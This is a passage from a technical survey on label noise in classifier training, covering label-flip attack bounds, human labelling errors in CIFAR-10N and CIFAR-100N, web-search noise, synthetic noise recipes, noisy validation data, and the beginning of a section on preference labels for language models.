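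| Dataset | Training examples | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (0 and 4) | 1,404 | 0.03 | 11 |
| Letters (D and O) | 1,335 | 0.7 | 38 |
| Loan applications | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 |
| Census incomes | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 |

The upper bounds are hard to interpret as the number of flips an attack needs. Gupta and colleagues require a linear classifier to fit every label after the flips. If no line separates the original classes, the count includes all the flips needed to make them separable, whether or not they affect the test point. This probably explains the bound of 3,548 flips for loans. On the same data, an earlier method that uses knowledge of the learner's model returned an answer for 60 percent of test points, with an average of only 42 flips. However, those flips produced the intended class less than half the time.

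The upper bounds can also be too low for a real attack, because training may produce a different classifier from the one the attacker planned for. When Gupta and colleagues made the proposed flips in the digit data and trained a new classifier, it gave the test point the intended class only 17 percent of the time.

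## Whether natural labelling errors are worse than random ones

An attacker chooses label flips that do damage, whereas annotators just make mistakes. Their mistakes probably depend on the input, as Oyen and colleagues expect, but that alone doesn't make them worse than random flips. Resampling noise also depends on the input, and it can leave every prediction unchanged. Whether annotators' mistakes are worse depends on where they fall and which kind of random noise they are compared with.

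### Human labels for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Measuring human error requires images whose true classes are already known. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, therefore paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to relabel the 50,000 training images in each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-10, three workers labelled each image. They had two minutes to label each batch of ten and earned 3 cents per batch, plus a bonus for those who did the most. The researchers blocked workers who answered in a fixed pattern, but never used the true labels to screen anyone.

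The result, CIFAR-10N, comes in several versions. Using one worker's label for each image gives a flip rate of 17 to 18 percent, and using the majority vote of the three workers gives 9 percent. The noisiest version uses a wrong label whenever at least one of the three gave one, which results in a flip rate of 40 percent.

No ordinary labelling process would produce that last version, because selecting the wrong labels requires knowing the right ones. It also exaggerates the noise on moderately difficult images. If each worker has a 21 percent chance of mislabelling an image, the chance that at least one of them does is above one half.

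Each image in CIFAR-100N has a label from one worker, who chose one of 20 broad groups and then a class within it, with example pictures for reference. Workers chose the wrong class for 40 percent of the images and the wrong group for 26 percent. Some of these errors are debatable. For example, workers tended to choose "man" for several photographs of a man holding a flatfish, but the official label is "flatfish".

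Flip rates like these depend heavily on how the labels are collected. An earlier project, CIFAR-10H, gave workers no time limit when labelling the CIFAR-10 test images and removed those who did badly on easy images. Only about 5 percent of its labels are wrong.

### Evidence that the errors depend on the image

Wei and colleagues tested whether class-dependent noise could explain the errors. They used a trained network to sort the images of each true class into five clusters of similar pictures, then counted how often workers gave each label in each cluster. Under class-dependent noise, the five clusters of a class should have nearly the same error pattern, but the patterns clearly differed for deer and some other classes. They then generated artificial class-dependent noise with the same transition matrix and compared it with the human labels. The difference was statistically significant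 for CIFAR-10N as a whole and for every class except "automobile".

Wei and colleagues' overall p-value, about $10^{-36}$, is probably too small, because the test treats ten repetitions with the same human labels as separate evidence. In CIFAR-100N, the difference was significant for only about half the classes. They conclude that human noise may be feature-independent for the rest. But with 500 images per class, each cluster contains only about 100 labels, so the test could easily miss a moderate difference.

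The three workers' votes give separate evidence that workers tended to err on the same images. If they had erred independently, with the same 17.7 percent chance of error on every image, a majority vote would have left about 6 percent of labels wrong with errors spread evenly over the wrong classes. It would have left about 8 percent wrong if workers who erred always chose the same wrong class. The actual figure is 9 percent. Some of this clustering may arise because whole classes are harder than others.

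### Human errors against class-dependent noise

Wei and colleagues also trained networks on both kinds of labels. Because the artificial noise had the same transition matrix, each class turned into each other class equally often in both datasets. The datasets differed only in which images had the wrong labels. These are some of the clean accuracies:

| Training method and labels | Human errors | Class-dependent noise |
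|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one worker's labels (17% wrong) | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| Ordinary, noisiest CIFAR-10N (40% wrong) | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| Early-learning regularization, noisiest CIFAR-10N | 83.6% | 81.9% |
| DivideMix, noisiest CIFAR-10N | 92.6% | 93.6% |
| Ordinary, CIFAR-100N (40% wrong) | 55.5% | 56.7% |

With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, human labelling errors lower accuracy by 6 to 9 points more than class-dependent noise does. This is good evidence for Oyen and colleagues' claim that tests are optimistic when their noise doesn't depend on the input. The noisiest version of the human labels inflates the 9-point figure, but the 6-point figure comes from labels that a real worker gave.

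However, the gap shrinks to about one point with DivideMix and reverses with early-learning regularization, which discourages memorisation. On CIFAR-100, the gap is only about one point even with ordinary training, which is within the variation between runs.

Even on CIFAR-10, human errors are far from the worst case. Ordinary training reaches 92.9 percent accuracy with clean labels, so one worker's errors lower accuracy by less than half a point for each percent of wrong labels. The most damaging noise could lower the Bayes classifier's accuracy by two points for each percent.

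Wei and colleagues attribute the gap to people's tendency to mislabel misleading or ambiguous images. They counted an image as memorised when a network gave some class a probability above 95 percent, and found that networks memorised wrong human labels more easily than wrong artificial ones. If people mislabel similar images in the same way, a network can learn that mistake as if it were a real pattern.

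The comparison doesn't include uniform noise. In the BadLabel experiments described above, networks at the end of ordinary training did worse under uniform noise than under feature-dependent noise near class boundaries, although uniform noise might be expected to do even less damage than class-dependent noise because it spreads the errors over more classes. Which type of noise does more damage can therefore depend on how much of the noise the network has memorised.

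### Wrong labels from web search

Many datasets get their labels from a search engine rather than annotators. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, compared labelling errors from image search with uniform noise at ten flip rates from 0 to 80 percent. They started from two clean datasets, Mini-ImageNet, with 100 classes of everyday objects and animals, and Stanford Cars, with 196 car models. For each class, they collected images with Google image search and asked three to five people whether each image matched the class name. They identified about 67,000 images with wrong labels this way.

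They made the random version by flipping labels in the original data, and the web version by replacing some of the original images with wrongly labelled web images. The table gives clean accuracy with half the labels wrong, first at the best point in training and then at the end. "Fine-tuned" networks were first trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs.

| Dataset and training | Random flips: best / final | Web errors: best / final |
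|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, fine-tuned | 80.9% / 50.5% | 80.3% / 72.9% |
| Mini-ImageNet, from scratch | 52.9% / 36.4% | 60.9% / 51.7% |
| Stanford Cars, fine-tuned | 58.8% / 44.1% | 78.4% / 76.7% |
| Stanford Cars, from scratch | 14.6% / 14.0% | 70.6% / 70.3% |

At the end of training, web errors did much less harm than random flips in all four settings. For the networks fine-tuned on Mini-ImageNet, though, this advantage depends entirely on when training stops, because the two kinds of error give almost the same peak accuracy. At a flip rate of 10 percent, even these networks' final accuracies are nearly the same, at 77.8 and 78.1 percent.

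Web errors were also harder to correct. Jiang and colleagues' MentorMix method favours examples whose labels look reliable and trains on blends of pairs of images. With half the labels wrong on Mini-ImageNet, it raised the best accuracy of networks trained from scratch by 16.3 points under random flips and 2.4 points under web errors. Random flips had been more harmful than web errors, but with MentorMix they were less harmful, with accuracy of 69.2 percent against 63.3 percent for web errors. On Stanford Cars, web errors still did less harm than random flips when fine-tuned networks used MentorMix.

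Oyen and colleagues object that such experiments change the inputs as well as the labels, and that nobody knows how the errors depend on the features. The change in inputs could explain much of the result. Some of the wrong images for "ladybug" show flies and other insects that belong to none of the 100 classes. A fly labelled "ladybug" teaches the network something false about flies, but no test image shows a fly. A random flip mislabels the kind of picture that the test contains. In the web version, the local flip rate at inputs like the test images may therefore be far below 50 percent.

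Jiang and colleagues partly answered this objection by building another version in which the correctly labelled images also came from the web. Fine-tuned networks on Mini-ImageNet were just as insensitive to the noise. The standard deviation of their final accuracy across the ten flip rates was 4.6 points, compared with 5.1 for the main web version and 20.5 for random flips. So the mixture of two image sources doesn't explain why web errors are mild. But the wrong images in this version could still show things outside the 100 classes, so the experiment leaves open whether wrong labels on pictures of those classes would be equally mild. That question matters a great deal for a theory of label flips, though it may not matter to someone who builds a dataset from web searches.

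### Vulnerability to small changes in the input

Wrong labels can damage a classifier without lowering its accuracy. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, studied classifiers that interpolate, which means that they fit every training label, including the wrong ones. They measured adversarial risk, the chance that somebody can make the classifier err by changing an input slightly. If $f^*$ gives the true class and $f$ is the trained classifier, the adversarial risk for changes of size up to $\rho$ is

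$$R_\rho=P\bigl(f(z)\neq f^*(x)\text{ for some } z \text{ within distance } \rho \text{ of } x\bigr).$$

Suppose one training image of a cat has the label "dog". An interpolating classifier must classify that image as a dog, even if it classifies everything around it as a cat. Its accuracy hardly changes, but an adversary can now cause an error on any cat picture within distance $\rho$ of the mislabelled one by changing it into that image. Correct labels nearby can't outweigh the wrong one, although they would for a Bayes classifier. The even spread that makes uniform noise harmless to accuracy hurts robustness, because it scatters these vulnerable regions across the whole input space.

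Paleka and Sanyal proved that uniform noise is therefore nearly as harmful as the worst poisoning at the same flip rate $\varepsilon$. Their poisoner builds a training set of $m$ examples and may place $\varepsilon m$ wrongly labelled ones anywhere among the possible inputs. The uniform noise flips a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels in a random sample of $T$ examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

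$$R^{\text{uniform}}_{2\rho}\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,R^{\text{poison}}_{\rho}\qquad\text{if}\qquad T\;\ge\;\frac{2m}{R^{\text{poison}}_{\rho}}\,\ln\frac{\varepsilon m}{\delta}.$$

The risks in this theorem include only the vulnerability that wrong labels cause, and leave out inputs that are vulnerable because they lie near a true class boundary.

The proof draws a ball of radius $\rho$ around each of the poisoner's points. Together these balls contain all the inputs that the poisoner has made vulnerable. The proof discards any balls that contain very few inputs, which loses at most half of the total. Each remaining ball is likely enough to receive a random example with a flipped label that, in a large sample, all of them get at least one. The flipped example needn't be at the centre of its ball, but any two points in the ball are at most $2\rho$ apart, so doubling the permitted change makes every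 input in the ball vulnerable again. The logarithm appears because the last few balls take a long time to receive a flipped example, just as the last few coupons take a long time to turn up when collecting a full set at random.

The "nearly as harmful" result for uniform noise assumes a much larger dataset. Suppose the poisoner mislabels 10 percent of 50,000 examples and makes half of all inputs vulnerable. For a 95 percent guarantee, the formula requires about 2.3 million examples under uniform noise, 46 times as many. At the same flip rate, that means 230,000 wrong labels, compared with the poisoner's 5,000. Fewer might be enough in practice, since the formula gives a sufficient number and not a necessary one. Under uniform noise, the attacker who alters the inputs must also be allowed to make changes twice as large.

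The theory is also limited when inputs have many dimensions, because the examples are then far apart and a classifier can confine each wrong answer to a tiny neighbourhood. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that a related theorem, which guarantees high adversarial risk under uniform noise, would need more than $10^{784}$ examples for images of handwritten digits, yet real networks become vulnerable with 50,000. They suspect that the way networks generalise spreads the effect of each wrong label much further than interpolation requires.

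### Why human errors were milder

Feature-dependent noise can do much less harm than uniform noise by this measure. Paleka and Sanyal give an example in which half of all inputs belong to a few common types and half to very many rare types. Uniform noise puts wrong labels among the common types, where each wrong label makes many inputs vulnerable. If the same number of errors falls only on the rare types, each error affects very few inputs, and an interpolating classifier can remain almost fully robust.

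They expected human errors to follow the second pattern, because people are more likely to mislabel unusual images. To test this, they trained networks to fit every label in CIFAR-100N and in the majority-vote version of CIFAR-10N, where 9 percent of labels are wrong. They then attacked the networks with small changes to the pixels of test images. On both datasets, networks trained with uniform noise at the same flip rate were more vulnerable than those trained on human errors. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on human errors were barely more vulnerable than those trained on clean labels.

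The mislabelled CIFAR-10 images also had higher memorisation scores, which measure how much worse a network does on an example when that example is missing from its training data. A high score suggests an unusual image. The higher scores support the explanation only if they are based on the original labels, since a network would struggle to predict any wrong label it hadn't seen.

These results are compatible with those of Wei and colleagues, who found that human errors lowered accuracy more than class-dependent noise did. Here, human errors caused less vulnerability than uniform noise. The two studies used different measures of harm and different random noise, so neither supports a general ranking of human and random errors.

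### Ambiguous cases and shared mistakes

As shown earlier, switching a prediction at an ambiguous input reduces accuracy only slightly. Annotators are also likely to resolve the ambiguity differently, so asking several of them helps. Majority voting halved the flip rate in CIFAR-10N.

Errors are much more serious when annotators share a misconception. Suppose each annotator has a 60 percent chance of giving each image in a group the same wrong label. A majority vote of three annotators is then wrong 65 percent of the time, and a vote of five is wrong 68 percent of the time, so collecting more labels makes the result worse. A classifier trained on these labels gets the whole group wrong, even if every image in it is clear.

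Shared mistakes of this kind were rare in CIFAR-10N. All three workers agreed on 60.27 percent of the images, and all three were right on 59.79 percent. They therefore agreed on a wrong label for about 0.5 percent, or 240 images. This fits the earlier estimate that human errors change the most probable class for very few CIFAR-10 images.

Labelling CIFAR-100 requires more knowledge than labelling CIFAR-10, such as how to tell an oak from a maple. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the workers' most common label was wrong. If that were true of every image in those three classes, the noisy Bayes classifier would lose three percentage points of accuracy. In a pilot study, Wei and colleagues found that combining three workers' labels reduced errors less than it had for CIFAR-10, as one would expect if the workers had the same gaps in their knowledge.

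Automatic labelling can produce shared mistakes too. *FNBench* (2025), a benchmark for training across many separate datasets, classes these separately as systematic errors. Its example is Clothing1M, a set of a million pictures from shopping websites, labelled automatically from the accompanying text. If the labelling program matches a common phrase to the wrong label, every garment described with that phrase gets the same wrong label.

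Experts can still make harmful labelling errors when they share an expectation. In the Asturias study mentioned earlier, around 40 percent of patients whose type 1 diabetes began after age 30 first received a diagnosis of type 2. Suppose this rate applied to all such patients and doctors never made the opposite error. Type 1 would then be the more common label only where its true probability was above 83 percent. Where that probability was between 50 and 83 percent, a classifier trained on the records would wrongly predict type 2. For patients just below 83 percent, a third of the labels would be wrong and accuracy would fall by 67 points, almost the largest drop that any noise could cause at that flip rate.

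The overall flip rate would still look harmless. Fewer than 5 percent of new cases in adults are type 1, so these mistakes would affect at most 2 percent of the labels. A second doctor with the same expectation would probably repeat the mistake, but a later C-peptide test could reveal it.

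## How tests of noise robustness generate their noise

Researchers can't control how often annotators make mistakes, so to vary the flip rate they have to create the errors themselves. For feature-dependent noise, they need a method that uses each input to decide whether to change its label and to which class. The main methods differ in how much each decision depends on the input.

| Recipe | Inputs most likely to get a wrong label | Wrong class |
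|---|---|---|
| Random projections | All equally likely | Chosen by a random function of the input |
| A trained model's second choice | Those near a class boundary | The model's runner-up |
| Distance to class centres | Probably those that resemble another class | One with a nearby centre |
| Votes on degraded inputs | Those that lose their distinguishing details | Whatever the degraded input looks like to a classifier |

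None of them deliberately puts errors on the clearest examples, as GapMax does.

### Random projections

Xia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Part-dependent Label Noise*, published a recipe that several later papers copied:

1. Draw a flip rate for each example from a normal distribution. Its mean is the intended average, its standard deviation is 0.1, and its range is limited to between 0 and 1.
2. For each true class, draw random weights that turn an input into one score per class.
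3. Drop the true class's score and convert the others into probabilities with the softmax function, which strongly favours the highest score.
4. Flip the label with the probability from step 1, and draw the wrong class from the probabilities in step 3.

*Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) calls the result "strongly instance-dependent" because two identical inputs get identical scores. The wrong class does depend on the input, but the flip rate does not, because step 1 does not use the input. Every input is therefore equally likely to get a wrong label, averaged over the random draws. This makes the recipe similar to uniform-x noise, whose effect on accuracy Oyen and colleagues could not distinguish from that of class-dependent noise.

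This noise can still do more harm than uniform noise. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so its random scores typically differ by tens, and softmax then gives almost all the probability to one wrong class. The spread at each input is therefore close to 1, which puts the tipping point near 50 percent. Xia and colleagues report that their method beats the best earlier ones by almost 10 points on CIFAR-10 at a 50 percent flip rate. The true class and that wrong class are nearly tied at this rate, so a small difference between methods can probably have a large effect.

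Later versions limit the noise on each example. *Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network* (2021) caps each example's flip rate. When the average flip rate is above 50 percent, *A Second-Order Approach to Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) keeps the probability of each wrong class below 90 percent of the true class's probability. If the features determine the class, this noise can't change the Bayes classifier, even when most of the labels are wrong.

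### A trained model's second choice

In *Learning with Feature-Dependent Label Noise*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2021) made both decisions depend on the input. They trained a network on clean CIFAR labels and treated its class probabilities as the clean posterior. They then redrew every label from those probabilities, which made the network the Bayes classifier for the new data.

To add noise, they flipped labels from the network's first choice to its second, with a probability that depends on the gap $g$ between the two. One of their three formulas is $1-g^3$, which gives 99.9 percent for a gap of 0.1, 87.5 percent for 0.5 and 27.1 percent for 0.9. They multiplied these probabilities by a constant to reach the average flip rate they wanted.

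They chose the runner-up class because they expected it to do the most harm, and Oyen and colleagues give the same reason for choosing it. But the flips fall mostly near the boundaries, as in GapMin, so most are wasted. Across the three formulas, ordinary training on CIFAR-10 reached 77 to 78 percent accuracy with 35 percent of labels wrong, and 42 to 46 percent with 70 percent wrong.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues also mixed feature-dependent and uniform noise, with total flip rates between 50 and 70 percent. Ordinary training reached 64 percent accuracy for each formula on the mixture with the most uniform noise, which was presumably near the top of that range. Accuracy was therefore about 20 points lower when a similar number of wrong labels all depended on the input.

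Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021), in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, used a pool of imperfect models instead of one good model. They trained these "raters" on about half of a dataset and had them label the rest. Each example then received the label of one randomly chosen rater. The wrong labels fall on examples that the raters misclassify, and less accurate raters flip more labels.

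On CIFAR-10, the resulting labels were slightly closer to human labels than labels with class-dependent noise were. When 13 percent of labels were wrong, the average distances were 0.180 and 0.196, on a scale from 0 (identical label distributions) to 1 (no overlap). Across several tasks, Gu and colleagues found that this noise tended to be harder to learn from than random flips with two classes, but easier with more.

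### Distance to class centres

GapMax requires the clean posterior, which nobody knows for real photographs. For their CIFAR experiments, Oyen and colleagues used an image hash. This is a code computed from the pixels by a fixed rule that gives similar-looking pictures similar codes. The rule involves no training, so the noise doesn't depend on what a classifier has learned.

Oyen and colleagues averaged the codes in each class to find its centre. For class-dependent noise, labels in each class flipped to the $s$ classes with the nearest centres, where $s$ is the spread. For feature-dependent noise, the flips depended on the distance from each image's code to those centres. They don't give the formula that turns distance into a flip probability. If a label is more likely to flip to a class whose centre is closer to the image's code, the errors fall on images that resemble another class, which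 is more like GapMin than GapMax. The image experiments therefore probably don't test the worst noise according to the theory.

They tested four methods designed to cope with noise or improve generalisation: CleanLab, Co-teaching, MixUp (which trains on blends of pairs of images) and SCE (which uses a loss less sensitive to wrong labels). The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, first for class-dependent and then for feature-dependent noise.

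| Spread and method | $\varepsilon=0.2$ | $\varepsilon=0.4$ | $\varepsilon=0.6$ | $\varepsilon=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, CleanLab | 88.4 / 88.6 | 83.4 / 82.5 | 21.7 / 32.1 | 4.5 / 22.1 |
| 1, MixUp | 90.6 / 88.7 | 77.8 / 76.1 | 12.3 / 41.8 | 5.2 / 11.0 |
| 1, Co-teaching | 87.2 / 87.2 | 67.8 / 64.0 | 22.8 / 28.8 | 6.2 / 12.4 |
| 1, SCE | 86.2 / 87.3 | 57.4 / 74.7 | 15.5 / 24.0 | 10.7 / 18.8 |
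| 2, CleanLab | 88.9 / 88.5 | 86.3 / 84.3 | 73.1 / 56.9 | 8.0 / 22.6 |
| 2, MixUp | 90.5 / 89.9 | 86.3 / 78.3 | 64.3 / 53.6 | 4.6 / 13.1 |
| 2, Co-teaching | 88.1 / 87.2 | 71.3 / 67.8 | 43.3 / 35.1 | 8.9 / 14.2 |
| 2, SCE | 86.6 / 87.7 | 82.7 / 77.7 | 42.9 / 33.7 | 6.3 / 17.0 |
| 5, CleanLab | 88.9 / 88.6 | 86.7 / 86.0 | 81.7 / 76.0 | 50.7 / 26.4 |
| 5, MixUp | 90.7 / 89.8 | 85.0 / 82.5 | 76.0 / 60.2 | 28.2 / 25.4 |
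| 5, Co-teaching | 88.1 / 88.0 | 71.2 / 70.5 | 50.2 / 46.7 | 22.2 / 17.7 |
| 5, SCE | 87.4 / 87.4 | 84.2 / 83.7 | 63.5 / 67.0 | 15.9 / 15.5 |

At a flip rate of 20 percent, the two kinds of noise differ by only a quarter of a point on average. This is weak support for the claim that feature-dependent noise does serious damage at low rates. The same paper's main evidence for that claim comes from GapMax and artificial data.

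The results support the claim better at 40 percent, where feature-dependent noise gives lower accuracy in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by 0.6 to 8 points. But in the remaining comparison, SCE with a spread of 1, accuracy is 17 points higher under feature-dependent noise.

At higher rates the order depends on the tipping point. With a spread of 1, class-dependent noise at 60 percent is past its tipping point of 50 percent. Feature-dependent noise at the same average rate can leave some images with a local flip rate below one half, and all four methods do better under it. With a spread of 2, the tipping point is 67 percent. Feature-dependent noise is worse by 8 to 16 points at a flip rate of 60 percent, but milder for all four methods at 80 percent. (Oyen and colleagues write that with a spread of 2 or 5, accuracy is lower on average under feature-dependent noise at these higher rates. For a spread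 of 2 at 80 percent, their own figures average 16.7 percent under feature-dependent noise and 6.9 percent under class-dependent noise.)

Feature-dependent noise starts to reduce accuracy at lower noise rates than class-dependent noise does, but it reduces accuracy less once the rate passes the tipping point for class-dependent noise. Oyen and colleagues call the decline more gradual. They found much the same pattern when they replaced the hash with features from a trained network. With those features, a spread of 1 and 60 percent noise, CleanLab reached 25.5 percent accuracy under class-dependent noise and 41.6 percent under feature-dependent noise. Their tables have no results for ordinary training and no error ranges, so small differences deserve little weight.

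### Votes on degraded inputs

In CILN, a benchmark by Islam and colleagues, classifiers label degraded inputs. Each setting applies one kind of damage, usually at one of three severities, and the training label is the answer of one randomly chosen classifier. They released 90 settings: 45 use CIFAR-10, 30 use MNIST and 15 use Adult, a table of personal records. The flip rates range from 6 to 75 percent.

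They compared CILN with the rater-based noise of Gu and colleagues at similar flip rates. These are some of the clean accuracies on CIFAR-10 when the learner received the original, undamaged images:

| Source of the wrong labels | Flip rate | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect raters | 10.8% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 69.2% |
| Light frost | 10.1% | 85.0% | 86.8% | 71.9% |
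| Imperfect raters | 19.4% | 79.1% | 82.3% | 68.8% |
| Moderate snow | 19.4% | 78.9% | 84.3% | 67.6% |
| Imperfect raters | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| Very low contrast | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% | 45.2% |
| Moderate pixel noise | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |

At low and medium noise rates, the source of the noise hardly matters. When nearly half the labels are wrong, Co-teaching does slightly better than ordinary training under rater noise but 16 points worse under noise from degraded images, a failure that a test using only rater noise would not have shown.

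The evidence on DivideMix is less clear. In this experiment it did worse than ordinary training even with 11 percent of labels wrong, although other studies find that it helps on CIFAR-10. Its low accuracy under degraded images may be partly due to a problem with the set-up.

Islam and colleagues attribute the failures to "attractor" classes, which collect wrong labels from many other classes. With moderate pixel noise, the share of images labelled "frog" rises from 10 to 32 percent, and only 24 percent of those images show frogs. About half of all wrong labels are therefore "frog". A network can learn early in training that "frog" is a common label, so these wrong labels get a low loss, and Co-teaching keeps examples with a low loss.

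They also suggest that the wrong labels are easy to learn because they match the damaged images. That can't be the whole explanation, since the networks in the table were never given the damaged images. For pixel noise, Co-teaching's accuracy was almost the same with damaged images (44.7 percent) as with the originals. For low contrast, the damaged images lowered its accuracy to 22.1 percent.

Stronger dependence on the input doesn't explain the failures either. Islam and colleagues measured how much the transition probabilities vary between images of the same class. The variation was 0.140 for low contrast and 0.152 for the raters at the high rate, yet Co-teaching did 23 points worse under low contrast. Class-dependent noise with the same attractor classes might have caused a similar failure, but they didn't test it.

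None of these settings comes close to the worst case for ordinary training. Between light frost and very low contrast, the flip rate rises by 37 points and accuracy falls by 26, or about 0.7 points for each additional percentage point of wrong labels. The worst noise can lower the Bayes classifier's accuracy by two points for each additional percentage point.

### Medical images

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, from December 2025, tests ten methods on seven datasets. The paper questions whether random projections resemble the mistakes of medical experts, so it replaces the random scores with the predictions of a model trained on clean images, which makes the wrong classes more plausible. But it still draws each flip rate without using the image, so the errors don't concentrate on difficult cases.

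On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images in nine classes, whether feature-dependent noise lowers accuracy more than uniform noise depends on when training stops. With 50 percent noise, the best accuracy during ordinary training was 93.8 percent under uniform noise and 76.6 percent under feature-dependent noise. By the end of training, accuracy was 52.3 percent under uniform noise and 56.5 percent under feature-dependent noise.

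All ten methods failed at 90 percent noise. Under uniform noise, no method could have succeeded at that rate, because it is above the 88.9 percent threshold for nine classes. The benchmark nevertheless lists the failure as a limitation of existing methods.

Co-teaching failed in a different way on DermaMNIST, a set of skin images in which one class dominates. With 20 percent feature-dependent noise, its best accuracy was 74.4 percent, compared with 80.6 percent for ordinary training. It discarded every correctly labelled example of two rare classes because these examples had a higher loss than most wrongly labelled ones, and it never classified an image from those classes correctly as a result.

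The benchmark also includes DRTiD, a set of retinal photographs labeled by community health workers and later by a consensus of experts. Ordinary training reached a best accuracy of 61.5 percent on DRTiD, and none of the ten methods matched it. DivideMix had the highest accuracy on PathMNIST with 50 percent feature-dependent noise, at 92.3 percent, but reached 53.6 percent on DRTiD. Accuracy under synthetic noise was therefore a poor guide to accuracy under real label errors, although the two datasets differ in more than their noise, since DRTiD has only 1,600 training images and unbalanced classes.

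### Why noisy validation data can hide the problem

People who train classifiers usually set aside some of their data for validation, to choose between methods and decide when to stop training. If the training labels are noisy, the validation labels normally are too. Xia and colleagues, for instance, set aside 10 percent of their noisy training examples.

Comparing classifiers on noisy held-out labels works fairly well under uniform noise, because the wrong labels mostly preserve the classifiers' ranking. Under feature-dependent noise, similar inputs get the same wrong labels in the training and held-out sets, so a classifier that has learned a mistake is scored as correct when it repeats it.

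Suppose 350 of 1,000 validation labels are wrong. If the errors are random, a classifier that has learned the true classes perfectly matches only the 650 correct labels, so its noisy accuracy is 65 percent and its clean accuracy is 100 percent. If the errors follow a pattern in the images and the classifier has learned that pattern too, it matches all 1,000 labels, but its clean accuracy is only 65 percent. Choosing by validation accuracy would then favor this classifier over one that had learned the true classes.

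*Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) showed this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images in ten classes. Its feature-dependent noise changed the labels of images that a trained network rated as similar to another class. The training and validation labels had the same kind of noise, while the test labels were clean.

| Flip rate | Uniform noise: validation / test | Feature-dependent noise: validation / test |
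|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88% / 91% | 93% / 89% |
| 35% | 58% / 89% | 83% / 76% |
| 55% | 39% / 87% | 76% / 57% |
| 75% | 22% / 81% | 65% / 43% |

At a flip rate of 35 percent, the classifier trained under feature-dependent noise scored 25 points higher on its validation set than the one trained under uniform noise, but 13 points lower on the clean test set. Using the whole training set instead of a tenth of it raised test accuracy from 82 to 89 percent under uniform noise, but left it at 76 or 77 percent under feature-dependent noise.

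If the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is known, the validation score puts bounds on clean accuracy. With 35 percent of labels wrong, correct predictions can match at most 65 percent of the labels. A classifier that scores 83 percent must therefore repeat the wrong label on at least 18 percent of all examples, so its clean accuracy is at most 82 percent. It is also at least 48 percent, because wrong labels can contribute no more than 35 points of the score. A noisy accuracy above $1-\varepsilon$ proves that the classifier has learned some of the errors, but $\varepsilon$ can't be determined from noisy labels alone.

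Noisy validation data can still help to decide when to stop training. In the medical benchmark, ordinary training on PathMNIST with 50 percent feature-dependent noise had a clean accuracy of 76.3 percent when noisy validation accuracy peaked, close to the best value of 76.6 percent and far above the final 56.5 percent. The flips in that benchmark fall on random images, so a network that memorises them individually also does worse on the validation set. The same rule was less reliable on the real errors in DRTiD, where it gave Co-teaching an accuracy of 36.9 percent, compared with 48.2 percent at the best point and 38.3 percent at the end of training.

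A small set of checked labels avoids the problem. With 400 randomly chosen examples, an accuracy near 76 percent has a standard error of about two points, which is small enough to distinguish it from 89 percent. The sample has to include examples that look easy, because a classifier may have learned errors there too.

### What a claim of robustness should state

A robustness test adds noise with transition probabilities $\eta$ to the training labels, trains a learner $A$ on the result and measures the harm $H$. A single test therefore gives the number $H(A(\eta))$, while a worst-case claim is about the largest such number at a given average flip rate:

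$$H(A(\eta))\;\le\;\max_{\eta'\text{ with average rate }\varepsilon} H(A(\eta')).$$

The worst case is at least as bad as the result of any one test, so a learner that passes a test could still do much worse under other noise. Ruling that out requires a proof, such as the $2\varepsilon$ bound for the noisy Bayes classifier or a certificate against label flips.

The formula also shows what a reader needs to know to interpret a result:

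- The average flip rate, counting only labels that are actually wrong.
- The placement of the flips. A recipe can count as instance-dependent and still spread errors evenly over the inputs.
- The wrong classes. With 60 percent class-dependent noise on CIFAR-10, CleanLab's accuracy was 21.7 percent at a spread of 1 and 81.7 percent at a spread of 5.
- The learner, including when its training stops and how it makes that decision.
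- The measure of harm, and whether the test labels are clean. Overall accuracy can hide the complete loss of a rare class.
- Whether the figure describes one recipe, an average over realistic noise or the worst case.

Oyen and colleagues, for example, would then report that a ResNet-32 network trained with CleanLab classified 82.5 percent of clean test images correctly when 40 percent of the CIFAR-10 training labels were wrong and the flips depended on image-hash distance with a spread of 1. This result covers only one way of generating noise, and other noise at the same rate could lower accuracy much more.

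## Preference labels and automatic graders in language-model training

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it further on judgements of its answers. These judgements include preference labels, where a person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. They also include the results of automatic graders, such as programs that compare the answer to a maths problem with a stored solution or run the model's code against tests. Both kinds of judgement can be wrong, and the errors probably depend on what the answers look like.

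### What makes a preference label wrong

A preference label fits the two-class framework. The input $x$ is a prompt with two answers, A and B, and the class is the better answer. The usual model of the clean posterior, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score $s$ and sets

$$p(x)=P(\text{A is better})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

Labellers may reverse the choice with a probability $\varepsilon(x)$ that is the same regardless of which answer is better. If this probability is below 50 percent, the same answer stays ahead, as in any two-class problem, but the preference looks weaker. A 30 percent flip rate makes a 90 percent preference look like 66 percent and reduces the difference in scores from 2.2 to 0.66. Training uses the size of this difference as well as its sign, so even random flips can do harm.

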